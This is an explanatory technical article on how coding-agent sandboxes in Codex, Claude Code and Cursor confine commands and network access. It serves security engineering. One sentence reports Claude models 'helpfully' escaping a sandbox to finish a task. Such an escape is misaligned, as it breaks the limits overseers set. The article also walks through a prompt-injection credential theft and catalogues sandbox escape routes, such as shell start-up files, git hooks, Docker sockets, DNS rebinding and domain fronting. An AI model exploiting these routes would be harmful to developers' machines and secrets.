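# Workspace sandboxes for coding agents: how they work, what they cost and why many stay switched off

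## What a workspace sandbox is and what it is meant to stop

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code and runs commands to complete a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The model itself only produces text. Software called the harness gives the model its tools, checks its requests and carries them out. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. A coding agent has both, and its most powerful execution tool is the shell, the program developers use to give the operating system typed commands.

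The agent works in a loop. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a failing test. The model writes a request to run the test suite, say `npm test`. The harness checks the request against its rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user to allow it through an approval prompt. If the command goes ahead, the harness starts it as a new process, collects its output and passes that text back to the model, which chooses the next step. Nobody sets this sequence in advance. Kim and colleagues count that as a basic difference from traditional software, where programmers fix most of the workflow.

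An operating system normally decides what a process may do based on the account that started it, and the harness runs under the developer's account. The agent's commands can therefore do whatever the developer can, such as read the private keys in `~/.ssh`, use stored cloud credentials or delete family photographs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's in-house attack team, starts from this problem.

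A workspace sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, that let a coding agent's commands write only in the workspace, the project directory where the user has told the agent to work. It usually restricts network access too. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes Claude Code's defaults, which are typical in that they restrict writing more than reading. Commands can write only in the working directory and its subdirectories, but they can read almost the whole computer. They can't reach an internet host until someone adds it to the domain allowlist.

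Codex has a comparable mode, `workspace-write`, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* places between `read-only` and `danger-full-access`. Codex uses its sandbox automatically under the default permissions, whereas Claude Code's is opt-in. Even inside the workspace, some files and directories are protected paths, which sandboxed commands may not change. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that Codex keeps `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only even inside a writable directory. If a command needs more access than the sandbox gives, the agent can make an escalation request to run it with wider rights.

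### Three sources of harm

The agent may simply make a mistake, such as misreading the situation or getting a path wrong and deleting a directory that nobody asked it to touch. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* observes that more capable models make fewer errors but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, sometimes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. It reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

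In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a file, web page or tool result, and the model follows it as if it were its user's instruction. According to NVIDIA's team, a coding agent can encounter such text in malicious repositories and pull requests, git histories, the instruction files that agents read when they start work on a project, and replies from outside tools. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's machine. Opening a pull request and waiting for somebody's agent to read it can be enough.

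Malicious code in a dependency can do harm even if the model behaves perfectly. A dependency is a package of other people's code that a project relies on, and installing or importing one can run that code. Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish indirect prompt injection from what they call malicious data injection, which includes harmful software packages. The two need different defenses. Training a model to resist injected instructions does not stop a package whose payload is ordinary code. Anthropic's engineers point out that pinning versions and reviewing source code addresses the bad code but misses instructions that a README might carry.

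An attack can also exploit a model's mistake. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) mentions malware that arrives through hallucinated package names, where the model invents a plausible name and a harmful package exists under it. The cause hardly matters for sandbox design, though. Prasakis treats the agent as the adversary, whether an attacker has steered it or it has gone wrong on its own, and considers only what it could reach.

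A workspace sandbox does not stop an agent from putting harmful code in the workspace. NVIDIA's team explicitly sets aside the risk of inaccurate or manipulated output. An agent can write a subtly insecure login function without breaking any of the sandbox's limits, because it is allowed to write code there. A malicious package that the agent installs in the workspace also stays there, and it gets the developer's full permissions as soon as the developer runs the program outside the sandbox.

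### Judging a command and confining a process

Before sandboxes became common in these products, the main safeguard was the permission check, in which the harness checks a command before it runs. A typical set of rules, from lecture slides at UT Austin, lets `git status` run without approval, requires approval for `git push` and blocks `sudo`. Users who tire of the approval prompts can turn on auto-approve, which makes the harness skip some or all of them.

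The check is weak because it works on the text of a command, and a command's name doesn't determine its effects. The harmless-sounding `npm test` runs whatever the project's `package.json` lists under "test", which the agent itself may have edited a minute earlier. `find` searches for files, but with `-delete` it erases them. `watch` runs another command repeatedly. Anthropic gives `find` and `watch` special treatment in Claude Code's permission rules, and a careful harness developer could keep adding such cases for a long time.

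The method fails completely for scripts, because the string `python build.py` does not show what `build.py` does. NVIDIA's team notes that agents increasingly write and run throwaway scripts. Once such a script starts, the harness cannot see or control what it does. Attackers exploit this by using a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one.

A sandbox restricts what a command can do while it runs. The harness starts the command under restrictions that the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces until the process ends. Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, so the kernel can refuse at that point, whatever the command is called. Any further processes the command starts (its child processes) inherit the same restrictions. For example, `npm test` may launch a shell that launches Python that launches `curl`, and the restrictions apply to all of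 them. Anthropic says the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that the agent's process enforces permission rules before a tool runs, while the kernel enforces the sandbox.

To the agent, a blocked action looks like an ordinary error. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents under operating-system restrictions, a write outside the permitted directories failed with the same error that any program gets from a read-only disk. Before each agent started, automatic probes tested whether nested shells, child processes or connections to bare IP addresses could get round the restrictions, and the benchmark discarded the attempt if a required test failed. This was a sensible precaution because the case for the sandbox depends on child processes inheriting its restrictions.

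The permission check is still needed when the agent runs in a sandbox. The kernel cannot distinguish a deletion the user wants inside the workspace from one that would ruin a day's work, or a welcome `git push` to an allowed host from a disastrous one. A rule or a person might. The permission check also covers more of the agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in file tools, hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set events) and MCP servers (separate programs that supply extra tools) run outside it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states that sandboxing is effective only "if all relevant effects are mediated". If a file tool could write anywhere without a check, the limits on the shell would provide almost no protection.

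OpenAI describes the sandbox as a boundary and the approval policy as the rule for when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. Commands that stay inside the boundary can run without a prompt, which is much of the sandbox's appeal for users who would otherwise approve requests all day and stop reading them.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the company's sandbox in October 2025, argued that limiting access to files or to the network is not enough on its own, and that a sandbox needs both limits.

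If a sandbox restricts writing but leaves the network open, a command cannot alter the developer's SSH key. Under Claude Code's default settings, however, it can read the key and send a copy to any server. An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 demonstrated a similar theft. A researcher used an ordinary-looking email to persuade an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included a request to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and post them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic classes this as direct prompt injection because the text came in through the user's own message, so the model's built-in defences had nothing unusual to detect. Its engineers concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the theft, either a block on the outgoing request or a file boundary that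 put the credentials out of reach.

Claude Code's sandbox limits network access by default, but Anthropic's documentation warns that `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.ssh/` stay readable until someone adds them to a list of denied paths. Adding them helps, but the network limit is still necessary because the agent can usually reach other secrets. It needs to read its own project, which often contains secrets such as API tokens in a `.env` file. Sandboxed commands also inherit the environment variables of the program that started them, including any credentials in those variables.

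In the reverse case, where the sandbox restricts the network but leaves all files writable, the command cannot contact anyone, but it can add a line to `~/.zshrc`, a file that the shell executes whenever the developer opens a terminal. That later shell is not a child of the sandboxed command, so it inherits none of the limits, and the new line runs with the developer's full rights and an open network. NVIDIA's team gives further examples. A command could place a doctored copy of `python` or `node` in `~/.local/bin`, where the developer's next session will find it, or rewrite addresses in `~/.gitconfig` so that sensitive data goes to the attacker.

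The same trick works within the workspace, which is why sandboxes have protected paths. Git hooks are scripts that Git runs automatically on events such as a commit. If a sandboxed command could write one, the developer's next manual commit would run it outside the sandbox. An agent's configuration files pose the same risk because they can define hooks and start-up commands for MCP servers. NVIDIA's team wants to stop the agent from changing these files even with the user's approval, and adds that a malicious hook configuration in a shared repository can reach everyone who clones it.

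NVIDIA's team calls three controls mandatory: restricting outgoing connections, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files anywhere. It only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace. This fits fairly well with the reasoning that a secret a command can read but not send is a less urgent problem than unrestricted outgoing connections, though the team also warns that exposed secrets remain a risk with network controls in place.

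Anthropic overstated the protection this pairing gives when it announced in 2025 that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". The company's later documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary" and warns that an exception on one side can undo a restriction on the other. Such exceptions are hard to avoid because ordinary tools, such as `kubectl` and `terraform`, may have to write outside the project directory. Anyone assessing a sandbox therefore needs two figures. The attack success rate is the share of checks for an attacker's intended effect that find the effect occurred. Task utility is the share of checks on the legitimate task that pass. A sandbox that refused every command would have a very low attack success rate, but its task utility would also be very low.

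### Other kinds of isolation

The alternatives differ mainly in how much of the user's machine they share with the agent's commands. A workspace sandbox shares nearly everything, including the real project files, the installed tools and the kernel. A container gives the commands their own view of the file system, the running processes and the network, but, as Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains, their requests still go to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let code escape. gVisor is a user-space kernel that sits between a container and the host's kernel and answers most requests itself. A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel but shares the hardware, the software that divides the hardware up, and any folders the user mounts. A cloud workspace runs on somebody else's computer and shares only the code and credentials the user provides. In the cloud sessions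 described in Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the user's GitHub token stays in a proxy outside the virtual machine. This order is only a rough guide to safety. Prasakis, who built a tool on small virtual machines, considers containers weaker, but leaves open how the sandbox built into macOS compares, because that depends on the threat. Anthropic also warns that a virtual machine's isolation depends on the security of the software that runs it. If the user mounts the project as a writable folder, a destructive command can wreck it as easily from inside a virtual machine as from a workspace sandbox.

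## Engineering documents: confining files and processes on Linux, macOS and Windows

Codex, Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, all rely on the operating system for confinement. macOS has a rule language made for this purpose, while Linux has several separate kernel features that developers must combine. Windows had nothing that suited a coding agent, so OpenAI built its own sandbox.

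A command starts out much the same way everywhere, and Codex is the easiest agent to follow because its source code is public. When the model asks to run `npm test`, the harness looks up the policy in force. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, traces the path from there, starting with `SandboxPolicy`, a short list in the code that includes read-only and workspace-write policies. The harness can't apply the policy to itself because it has to stay connected to OpenAI's servers, so it starts a small helper program. The helper applies the restrictions to itself and then becomes the requested command, which cannot remove them.

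macOS comes with such a helper. On Linux, OpenAI at first restricted a single thread inside Codex, then wrote a helper comparable to the Mac one. OpenAI explained in a commit message that the first approach meant maintaining two code paths and was harder to reason about.

### Linux: a private view of the disk

Codex and Claude Code both use bubblewrap on Linux, an open-source program (the command is `bwrap`) that starts another program with an altered view of the computer. The README of OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, in its version of 28 April 2026, lists the options that Codex passes to it. For a project in `/home/ana/app`, a simplified call would look like this:

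```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --bind /home/ana/app /home/ana/app \
      --ro-bind /home/ana/app/.git /home/ana/app/.git \
      --ro-bind /home/ana/app/.codex /home/ana/app/.codex \
      --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      --proc /proc \
      npm test
```

A mount makes a directory tree appear at some place in the file system. The first line mounts the whole disk over itself as read-only. The second mounts the project over itself as writable. Later mounts cover earlier ones, so the next two lines can make `.git` and `.codex` read-only again inside the writable project. If `npm test` now tries to change `~/.zshrc`, the kernel blocks the change and returns the error for a read-only disk. The mounts exist only for this command and its child processes, so the developer's editor, open on the same files, can still save anywhere.

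The `--unshare` options give the command private versions of resources that processes normally share. The command gets its own list of processes, so it cannot see the developer's browser or send signals to the harness. The fresh `/proc`, the directory where Linux publishes information about running processes, shows only the processes on that list. `--unshare-net` leaves the command without a network connection.

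`--unshare-user` gives the process a private user namespace, which makes the rest possible. Mounting normally requires administrator rights, but inside the namespace the process has such rights only over its own view of the system.

Ubuntu 24.04 restricts this feature by default through the AppArmor security module. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell users to load an AppArmor profile that makes an exception for `bwrap`, and OpenAI says Ubuntu 25.04 already ships one. According to Anthropic's documentation of June 2026, if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and then runs commands without it, unless someone has set `failIfUnavailable`. A developer who misses the warning may therefore wrongly assume that the sandbox is running. Codex also warns at start-up, and it rejects the commands when it detects that bubblewrap cannot work, as on the older version of Microsoft's Linux layer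 for Windows.

Bubblewrap can't mount a fresh `/proc` inside an unprivileged container. Codex has an option to skip that mount. Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting reuses the container's `/proc`, which exposes information about other processes in the container. Anthropic warns that this considerably weakens security and advises it only where the outer container already provides enough isolation.

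A mount needs an existing path to attach to, so missing files are harder to protect. If a project has no `.codex` directory, a sandboxed command might create one and fill it with hostile settings. Codex's helper prevents this by mounting `/dev/null`, the system's empty device, at the first missing part of the path. It does the same when part of a protected path is a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, because a command could otherwise repoint the link. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, in a copy from May 2026, describes a slightly weaker rule, under which `.codex` and `.agents` are read-only when they exist as directories. Anyone who depends on this protection can test it with `codex sandbox`, which runs any command under the current policy.

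Overlapping rules also depend on the order of mounting. OpenAI's README gives the example of a writable `/repo`, a forbidden `/repo/a` and a writable `/repo/a/b`. The helper applies these rules from the broadest path to the narrowest, so each exception overrides the broader rule.

### What seccomp adds

Mounts only control access to files. With seccomp, the kernel filters system calls, which are the requests programs make to it. The filter can check which call a program is making and the raw numbers passed with it. It can, for example, block every attempt to open a network socket, but it can't block access to one particular file, because a file name reaches the kernel as a memory address that the filter cannot follow.

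Codex installs a seccomp filter for network calls inside the bubblewrap environment. It also sets the `PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS` flag, which stops programs such as `sudo` from raising a command's rights. On 28 April 2026, OpenAI extended the filter to block two calls that let one process read or change another's memory. Some helper processes inside the sandbox carry the command's permitted network traffic and run under the same account as the command. Without the new block, a hostile command might have bypassed the intended connection and tampered with the helpers' memory, which file rules would not have prevented.

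The seccomp filter is optional in Claude Code. It blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Blocking them matters because, as Anthropic notes, access to the socket of Docker, a program for running containers, effectively gives a command access to the whole host.

### Why Landlock became the fallback

Descriptions of Codex from 2025, now outdated, give a different Linux design. OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details* (August 2025) and Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (November 2025) both name Landlock and seccomp.

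Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process restrict its own access to files without administrator rights or mounts. The process first lists the kinds of access the kernel should control, such as writing, and then adds rules that each grant some access to a directory and everything below it. Once the rules take effect, the kernel refuses any controlled access that no rule grants, and child processes inherit the restriction.

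No rule can take access away, so making the workspace writable also makes `.git/hooks` writable. Granting write access separately to every item in the workspace except `.git` would let the agent edit `package.json` but not create a new file beside it. Creating a file requires a right on the workspace directory itself, and that right would also cover `.git`.

In early 2026 OpenAI tried to supplement Landlock in Codex, then replaced it with bubblewrap. A 14 January commit to *codex-core* added a step that mounted some paths read-only before the Landlock rules took effect. OpenAI had removed that step by 27 January, and on 2 February it added bubblewrap's source code to Codex. Bubblewrap became the default in version 0.115.0. Claude Code's Linux sandbox already used bubblewrap when it launched in October 2025.

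Codex still supports Landlock, but only for users who set `features.use_legacy_landlock = true`. If `bwrap` is missing, Codex uses its bundled copy of bubblewrap rather than falling back to Landlock. Even with this setting, Codex automatically uses bubblewrap for policies that have a read-only or forbidden path inside a writable directory. If a user forces Landlock on a policy it cannot enforce, Codex refuses to run the command.

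OpenAI appears to consider bubblewrap a stronger sandbox than Landlock. After the change, sandboxed commands failed on some Linux distributions that ship an old version of bubblewrap without an option Codex needed. Switching everyone back to Landlock would have fixed this, but OpenAI chose to use its bundled copy of bubblewrap on those machines, partly because a general return to Landlock "weakens the default Linux sandbox".

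*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes Cursor's Linux sandbox as of February 2026, when it used Landlock and seccomp directly, without bubblewrap. Cursor's users can list files in `.cursorignore` that the agent should not touch, but none of the open-source tools that Haugland's team looked at could enforce such a list. Cursor therefore supplements Landlock with an overlay file system on the workspace, a layer that can substitute individual files, and replaces each ignored file with a copy that sandboxed commands can neither read nor change. Haugland reports that finding and remounting the ignored files is the slowest part of the Linux sandbox.

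### macOS: Seatbelt and its deprecated entrance

Seatbelt is the sandbox in the macOS kernel. The `sandbox-exec` program, which comes with macOS, runs a command under a profile, a set of rules written in Seatbelt's own language. Codex calls `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec` with a profile that corresponds to the user's sandbox mode. The kernel checks each operation against the profile as it happens, and every child process stays under the same profile.

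The harness can write a new profile for every run. Cursor builds its profile from workspace settings, administrator settings and the user's `.cursorignore`. In March 2026, OpenAI's profile for Codex allowed writing under the configured directories but kept `.git` and `.codex` read-only. If `.git` is a file that points to a Git directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too.

Haugland prints part of Cursor's profile. Three of its rules, with some escape characters removed, are enough to show the language:

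```
(deny file-write* (regex "^.*/\.vscode($|/.*)"))
(deny file-write* (regex "^.*/\.cursorignore$"))
(deny file-write* (regex "^.*/\.git/hooks($|/.*)"))
```

`deny file-write*` forbids every kind of writing to matching paths. The opening `^.*/` matches parent directories at any depth, so the rules also cover nested repositories. The first rule protects `.vscode`, where the editor keeps settings and tasks, some of which can run commands. Its ending matches both the directory and everything in it. The second rule stops the agent from exposing a secret by editing the ignore list. The third protects the Git hooks.

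Another rule protects `.cursor` except for five subdirectories: `rules`, `commands`, `worktrees`, `skills` and `agents`. This is convenient when a user asks the agent to write down a project convention for next time, but the sandbox would also let an agent manipulated by prompt injection leave instructions for later sessions to read.

#### The mechanisms Cursor turned down

Cursor evaluated three other ways to confine commands on a Mac. One was App Sandbox, Apple's system for programs in the Mac App Store. To use it, Cursor would have had to sign every program an agent might run, including those the agent had just compiled. Besides the work involved, Haugland saw a security problem with signing them, because a program the agent had written or altered could inherit the trust that macOS places in Cursor.

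Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs. That may be acceptable for a web server, but building a Mac application requires the Mac compiler and libraries. Haugland also calls the start-up delay and memory use of virtual machines unacceptable, but gives no numbers. That judgement deserves some caution because small virtual machines have become quicker to start. The timing tests cover measured delays.

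That left Seatbelt, which Apple introduced in 2007. Apple deprecated its `sandbox-exec` command in 2016, so it advises developers against relying on the command and doesn't promise to keep it. Ten years later the command still works, and Haugland points out that Chrome depends on Seatbelt too. Apple's own App Sandbox uses the same kernel machinery, so Apple seems unlikely to remove the enforcement itself. The greater risk is that a macOS update removes the command or changes how it treats some rule, and every agent built on it has to adapt at short notice. Documentation is also thin, and Haugland links to a 2011 guide on a reverse engineer's website to explain Seatbelt.

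Seatbelt has one clear advantage over the Linux designs because it applies patterns at the moment of access, so a rule against writing to `.git/hooks` covers hooks that did not exist when the command started. On Linux, Codex must search the disk for files that match a pattern and mask each one before it launches the command. A secret that another program writes during a long-running command can remain unmasked. Haugland would have liked to filter file operations on Linux the way macOS does, but seccomp does not provide easy access to the file path.

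### Windows: a second identity for the agent's commands

When David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or give the agent full access. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI built a sandbox to address this. His account is undated, but the design was in place by May 2026, when OpenAI's documentation listed its settings.

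He first considered what Windows already had. AppContainer strongly isolates an application, but the resources the application will need must be known in advance, and a coding agent may call Git, Python, a compiler or any other program on the machine. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop, so it would have kept the agent away from the developer's real files and tools, which the agent needs. Windows Home also doesn't include it.

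The third candidate was integrity labels, which Windows uses to mark processes and files as low, medium or high in trust. A low-integrity process cannot write to a medium-integrity file. Codex could have run at the low level with the workspace relabelled to match, but then every low-integrity process on the computer, not just Codex, would have been able to write to the developer's source code.

OpenAI therefore combined older parts of Windows. Every user and group has a security identifier, or SID, and each file has an access control list that sets what each SID may do with it. Windows also lets software create a SID that belongs to no user. Codex creates one called `sandbox-write` and adds it to the access lists of the workspace and any extra writable directories. It then denies that SID write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` in the workspace.

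On Windows, Codex launches each command with a write-restricted token. A token records a process's identity and rights, and this kind makes Windows check every write twice. The user must have permission, and so must at least one security identifier (SID) on a short list attached to the token. Suppose a command tries to change `C:\Users\ana\notes.txt`. The first check passes because Ana owns the file. The second fails because the file's access list doesn't mention `sandbox-write`, the SID on the token's list, so Windows refuses the write. Both checks pass in the workspace, where the access list grants `sandbox-write` permission. Child processes inherit the token.

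The short list also contains the SIDs for "Everyone" and the current login session. Any directory that another program has left writable for everyone therefore passes the second check too. This gap is worth looking for on an old Windows machine with a lot of software.

This first version needed no administrator rights. Its file protection worked, but its network limits were weak. Codex set environment variables that directed programs' traffic to a non-working address, but programs could ignore them. Wiesen wanted to use Windows Firewall, which could not identify processes by their synthetic SID but could identify them by user.

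The second version therefore creates two extra Windows accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and the agent's commands run under one of them. Firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from the offline account. Setting this up takes administrator approval. It also makes starting a command more roundabout, because Windows would not reliably let the ordinary Codex process launch a restricted process that belonged to another user:

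1. Codex starts a small program, `codex-command-runner.exe`, under the sandbox account.
2. The runner takes its own token and makes a write-restricted version of it.
3. The runner launches the requested command with the restricted token.

One Windows user normally cannot read another's profile directory, so commands run under the new sandbox accounts could no longer open many of the developer's files. OpenAI granted the accounts read access to the developer's profile, the Windows directory, the program directories and some others, to keep developer tools working and to match Linux and macOS. On those systems, users who want to restrict reading have to remove access. Granting access on Windows can be slow, so it runs as a background job.

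Wiesen acknowledges that changing access lists across a large workspace can be slow and that it modifies the real file system. Changing the policy later means repeating the work, whereas on macOS Codex just generates a different profile.

#### The detour through Linux

Cursor and Claude Code avoided all this by using WSL2, Microsoft's way of running a real Linux kernel inside Windows. In February 2026 Cursor ran its Linux sandbox in WSL2. Haugland, like Wiesen, says most of the Windows mechanisms suit browsers and don't support general developer tools. Cursor was working with Microsoft on better ones. Claude Code's sandbox did not support native Windows in June 2026 either, and Anthropic told Windows users to run the whole agent in WSL2. The older WSL1 doesn't work because it cannot create the user namespaces that bubblewrap needs.

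WSL2 adds little inconvenience for developers whose projects already build on Linux, but it is a poor fit for Windows software. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code cannot start Windows programs such as `powershell.exe`, because WSL passes these to Windows through a Unix socket that the sandbox blocks. The user can exempt a command, which then runs without a sandbox. Codex can use the Linux sandbox in WSL2 or its own sandbox on native Windows. *Harness Engineering* cites Codex's coverage of Linux, macOS and Windows as one reason for treating its safety controls as the most extensive in the comparison.

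### Which files a command may read and change

The sandboxes differ more in their mechanisms than in their policies. Codex and Claude Code both restrict writing more than reading, because development tools need to read files from many places. A single test run may load a compiler from `/usr`, a language runtime from the home directory and certificates from somewhere else. Listing every such place in advance is tedious, and a missing entry breaks the command. Normal work writes outside the project much less often, so forbidding those writes breaks less.

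Both products allow extra writable directories. Codex uses the `writable_roots` setting for these and includes `/tmp` in the workspace by default. Claude Code uses `allowWrite`, which Anthropic recommends over exempting a whole tool from the sandbox. For example, if `kubectl` needs to write to `~/.kube`, allowing that directory leaves the other limits on `kubectl` in place.

The products differ most in what they hold back inside the workspace:

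| | Codex (May to July 2026) | Claude Code (June 2026) | Cursor (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding files from the agent's commands | `deny` entries in a permission profile | `denyRead`, with `allowRead` for exceptions | `.cursorignore` |
| Git data | All of `.git` read-only | In linked worktrees, shared `.git` writable except `hooks` and `config` | `hooks` and `config` read-only |
| The agent's own files | `.codex` and `.agents` read-only | `settings.json` files read-only | `.cursor` read-only except five subdirectories |

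A Git commit writes to `.git`, so under Codex's rule the agent has to ask to run it outside the sandbox. The rule also stops a confused agent from deleting the project's history, which may be the only way to undo its other mistakes. Cursor's printed rules, and Claude Code's for linked worktrees, protect only the two places from which Git can be made to run other programs, so commits work without a prompt but the agent can delete the history. Codex's list names `.git` only directly under each writable directory, so as worded it does not cover a separate repository cloned into a subfolder, which Cursor's patterns would catch.

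Codex's newer way of writing a policy is the permission profile. OpenAI's *Permissions*, in a copy from July 2026, describes profiles as a beta feature. A short one for an agent that is to repair tests in one project and a shared library might read:

```
default_permissions = "fix-tests"

[permissions.fix-tests]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.fix-tests.workspace_roots]
"~/code/shared-lib" = true

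[permissions.fix-tests.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
".github" = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The first line makes `fix-tests` the default Codex profile. The `extends` line bases it on the built-in `:workspace` profile, which allows writing in the workspace and the temporary directories. OpenAI recommends extending a built-in profile to keep its basic protections, such as a read-only `.codex`. The next entry makes the shared library directory writable too.

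The rules under the last heading apply to every writable directory in the profile, including the project and the library. `.github` often contains scripts that run on a company's build servers, and `read` lets the agent read them but not change them. `deny` forbids both reading and writing. `**` stands for any depth of subdirectory, and `*.env` for any name that ends in `.env`. A file called `.env.local`, a common place for secrets, doesn't end that way, so it stays readable unless it has its own line.

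In these profiles, narrower rules override broader ones, and `deny` takes precedence when rules cover the same path. On Linux, the sandbox searches for matching files before each command starts. Users can limit the search depth to save time, but secrets below that depth are then left unmasked.

Claude Code can restrict reading in a similar way. In the project's settings file, `"denyRead": ["~/"]` together with `"allowRead": ["."]` blocks the home directory except for the project, because the dot means the project. In the user's own settings file, the dot means `~/.claude`, so the same two lines stop the agent from reading the code it is supposed to work on.

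For part of 2026 it was unclear whether Codex's limits on reading worked. OpenAI added them to its bubblewrap sandbox on 27 February. When a policy restricts reading, the helper starts with an empty file system and adds only the permitted directories, instead of mounting the whole disk. But Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* (2026), a guide for the university's own users, warned that as of April Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of configuration. The July documentation describes `deny` rules in detail, which suggests progress but does not show that the rules work.

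It also contains a plausible way to get Duke's result by accident, because profiles do not combine with the older sandbox settings. If `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex uses the older settings and ignores the profile, unless an administrator has required profiles. One forgotten line can therefore switch off every `deny` rule a user has written. In September 2026, OpenAI's sample configuration still set `sandbox_mode`, so the risk was real.

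The older settings appear to be being phased out. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 0.170.0 (18 November 2026) moved the sandbox documentation and tests to permission profiles. The release also fixed a bug that could make child threads lose their sandbox restrictions. A thread in Codex is a conversation with the agent, and one thread can start another. The kernel automatically passes limits from a process to its children, but it doesn't track Codex threads, so the harness has to pass the policy correctly to each child thread.

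## Engineering documents: network access and permission to leave the sandbox

A sandbox can block all network access, or it can allow connections only through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy forwards connections only to hosts on a domain allowlist.

Codex removes the network by default. `npm install` then fails, and so does a script that tries to post a stolen file. Nobody has to maintain a list, but the agent needs permission to install a package, push a commit or run a test that calls a web service. Codex also has a proxy, controlled by a separate setting. To allow one package registry, a user needs both of these:

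```
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "registry.npmjs.org" = "allow" }
```

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the second block alone does nothing, because the network stays off. The first block alone gives every command unrestricted internet access. Someone who only wanted to install packages could easily make the mistake of using it alone.

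Claude Code uses a proxy from the start, with an empty allowlist. When a command tries to reach a new host, the connection waits for a decision. Cursor also has a proxy-style filter, but its *Run Modes* lists dozens of hosts that are allowed by default, including `registry.npmjs.org`, `pypi.org` and `github.com`. Package installation therefore usually works without any set-up, but commands can also reach many more hosts by default.

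### How traffic ends up at the proxy

Programs such as npm and `curl` read the proxy's address from the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` and send their requests there. A hostile program can ignore these variables, which was the weakness of Codex's first Windows sandbox, so the operating system has to block every other route to the network. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runs each command in a network namespace with no connection to the real network, and a relay carries traffic to the proxy through a Unix domain socket. On macOS, Seatbelt by default allows connections only to the proxy.

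To download a package, npm connects to the proxy and requests a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`. The proxy checks that name against its allowed and denied domains. If the name is allowed, the proxy opens the connection and forwards the encrypted data. Otherwise, it returns a 403 response, the web's standard code for a refusal.

Some harmless programs, including most database drivers and plain `ssh`, also ignore the proxy variables, so in Claude Code's sandbox they can't connect even to an allowed host. The error is something like "Network is unreachable", which looks like a broken connection, and adding the host to the allowlist again won't help. Anthropic's remedy is to run the command outside the sandbox, so a developer who only needs a database connection gives that command full access to the computer.

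An allowed domain name can also lead to an unexpected address. Whoever controls the domain can point it at `127.0.0.1`, the developer's own machine, or at `169.254.169.254`, where machines in many clouds get temporary credentials. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address the name resolved to. It now refuses names that resolve only to local addresses. Codex performs a similar check and also refuses private company networks. OpenAI acknowledges that the check reduces but does not eliminate the risk of DNS rebinding, an attack in which a domain gives a harmless address when the proxy checks it and a local one when the connection opens.

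### Local sockets to privileged services

Blocking internet access does not block Unix domain sockets such as Docker's, which a command can use to make a program outside the sandbox start processes.

Zed's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for a code editor with a built-in agent, gives the same reason for blocking these sockets and lists the Linux desktop's session bus as another way out of the sandbox. On macOS, which has similar escape routes, Zed lets sandboxed commands reach only a short list of system services. The list excludes LaunchServices and launchd because both can launch programs outside the sandbox. Claude Code blocks Apple Events, the messages Mac programs use to control one another. Its `allowAppleEvents` setting lifts the block so that tools such as `open` work, but it also lets sandboxed commands launch other applications outside the sandbox.

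Legitimate tools also use such sockets, including `ssh-agent`, which holds a developer's unlocked keys. Apache Magpie's *sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide from an open-source project, explains that recent Linux versions of Claude Code block the creation of any Unix socket without checking its path, so adding the path to an allowed list has no effect. The developer sees "Permission denied" from `git push` and may well spend an hour checking their keys.

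Services on `localhost` raise the same problem. Under Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, each command gets a private `localhost`, so it cannot directly reach a server the developer started elsewhere. On macOS, `allowLocalBinding` opens every local port. Anthropic warns that a command could then use a debugger listening there without a password to act outside the sandbox.

### Data can leave through an allowed host

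If a developer allows `github.com` so that the agent can fetch a library, a malicious script carrying an attacker's GitHub access token can push the developer's secrets to the attacker's repository. By default, Claude Code's proxy reads the hostname but does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot distinguish this upload from a legitimate one.

The command supplies the hostname, so the hostname may be false. In domain fronting, the visible part of a connection names an allowed host, while the encrypted part requests a different site served by the same hosting company. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could reach hosts outside the allowlist this way.

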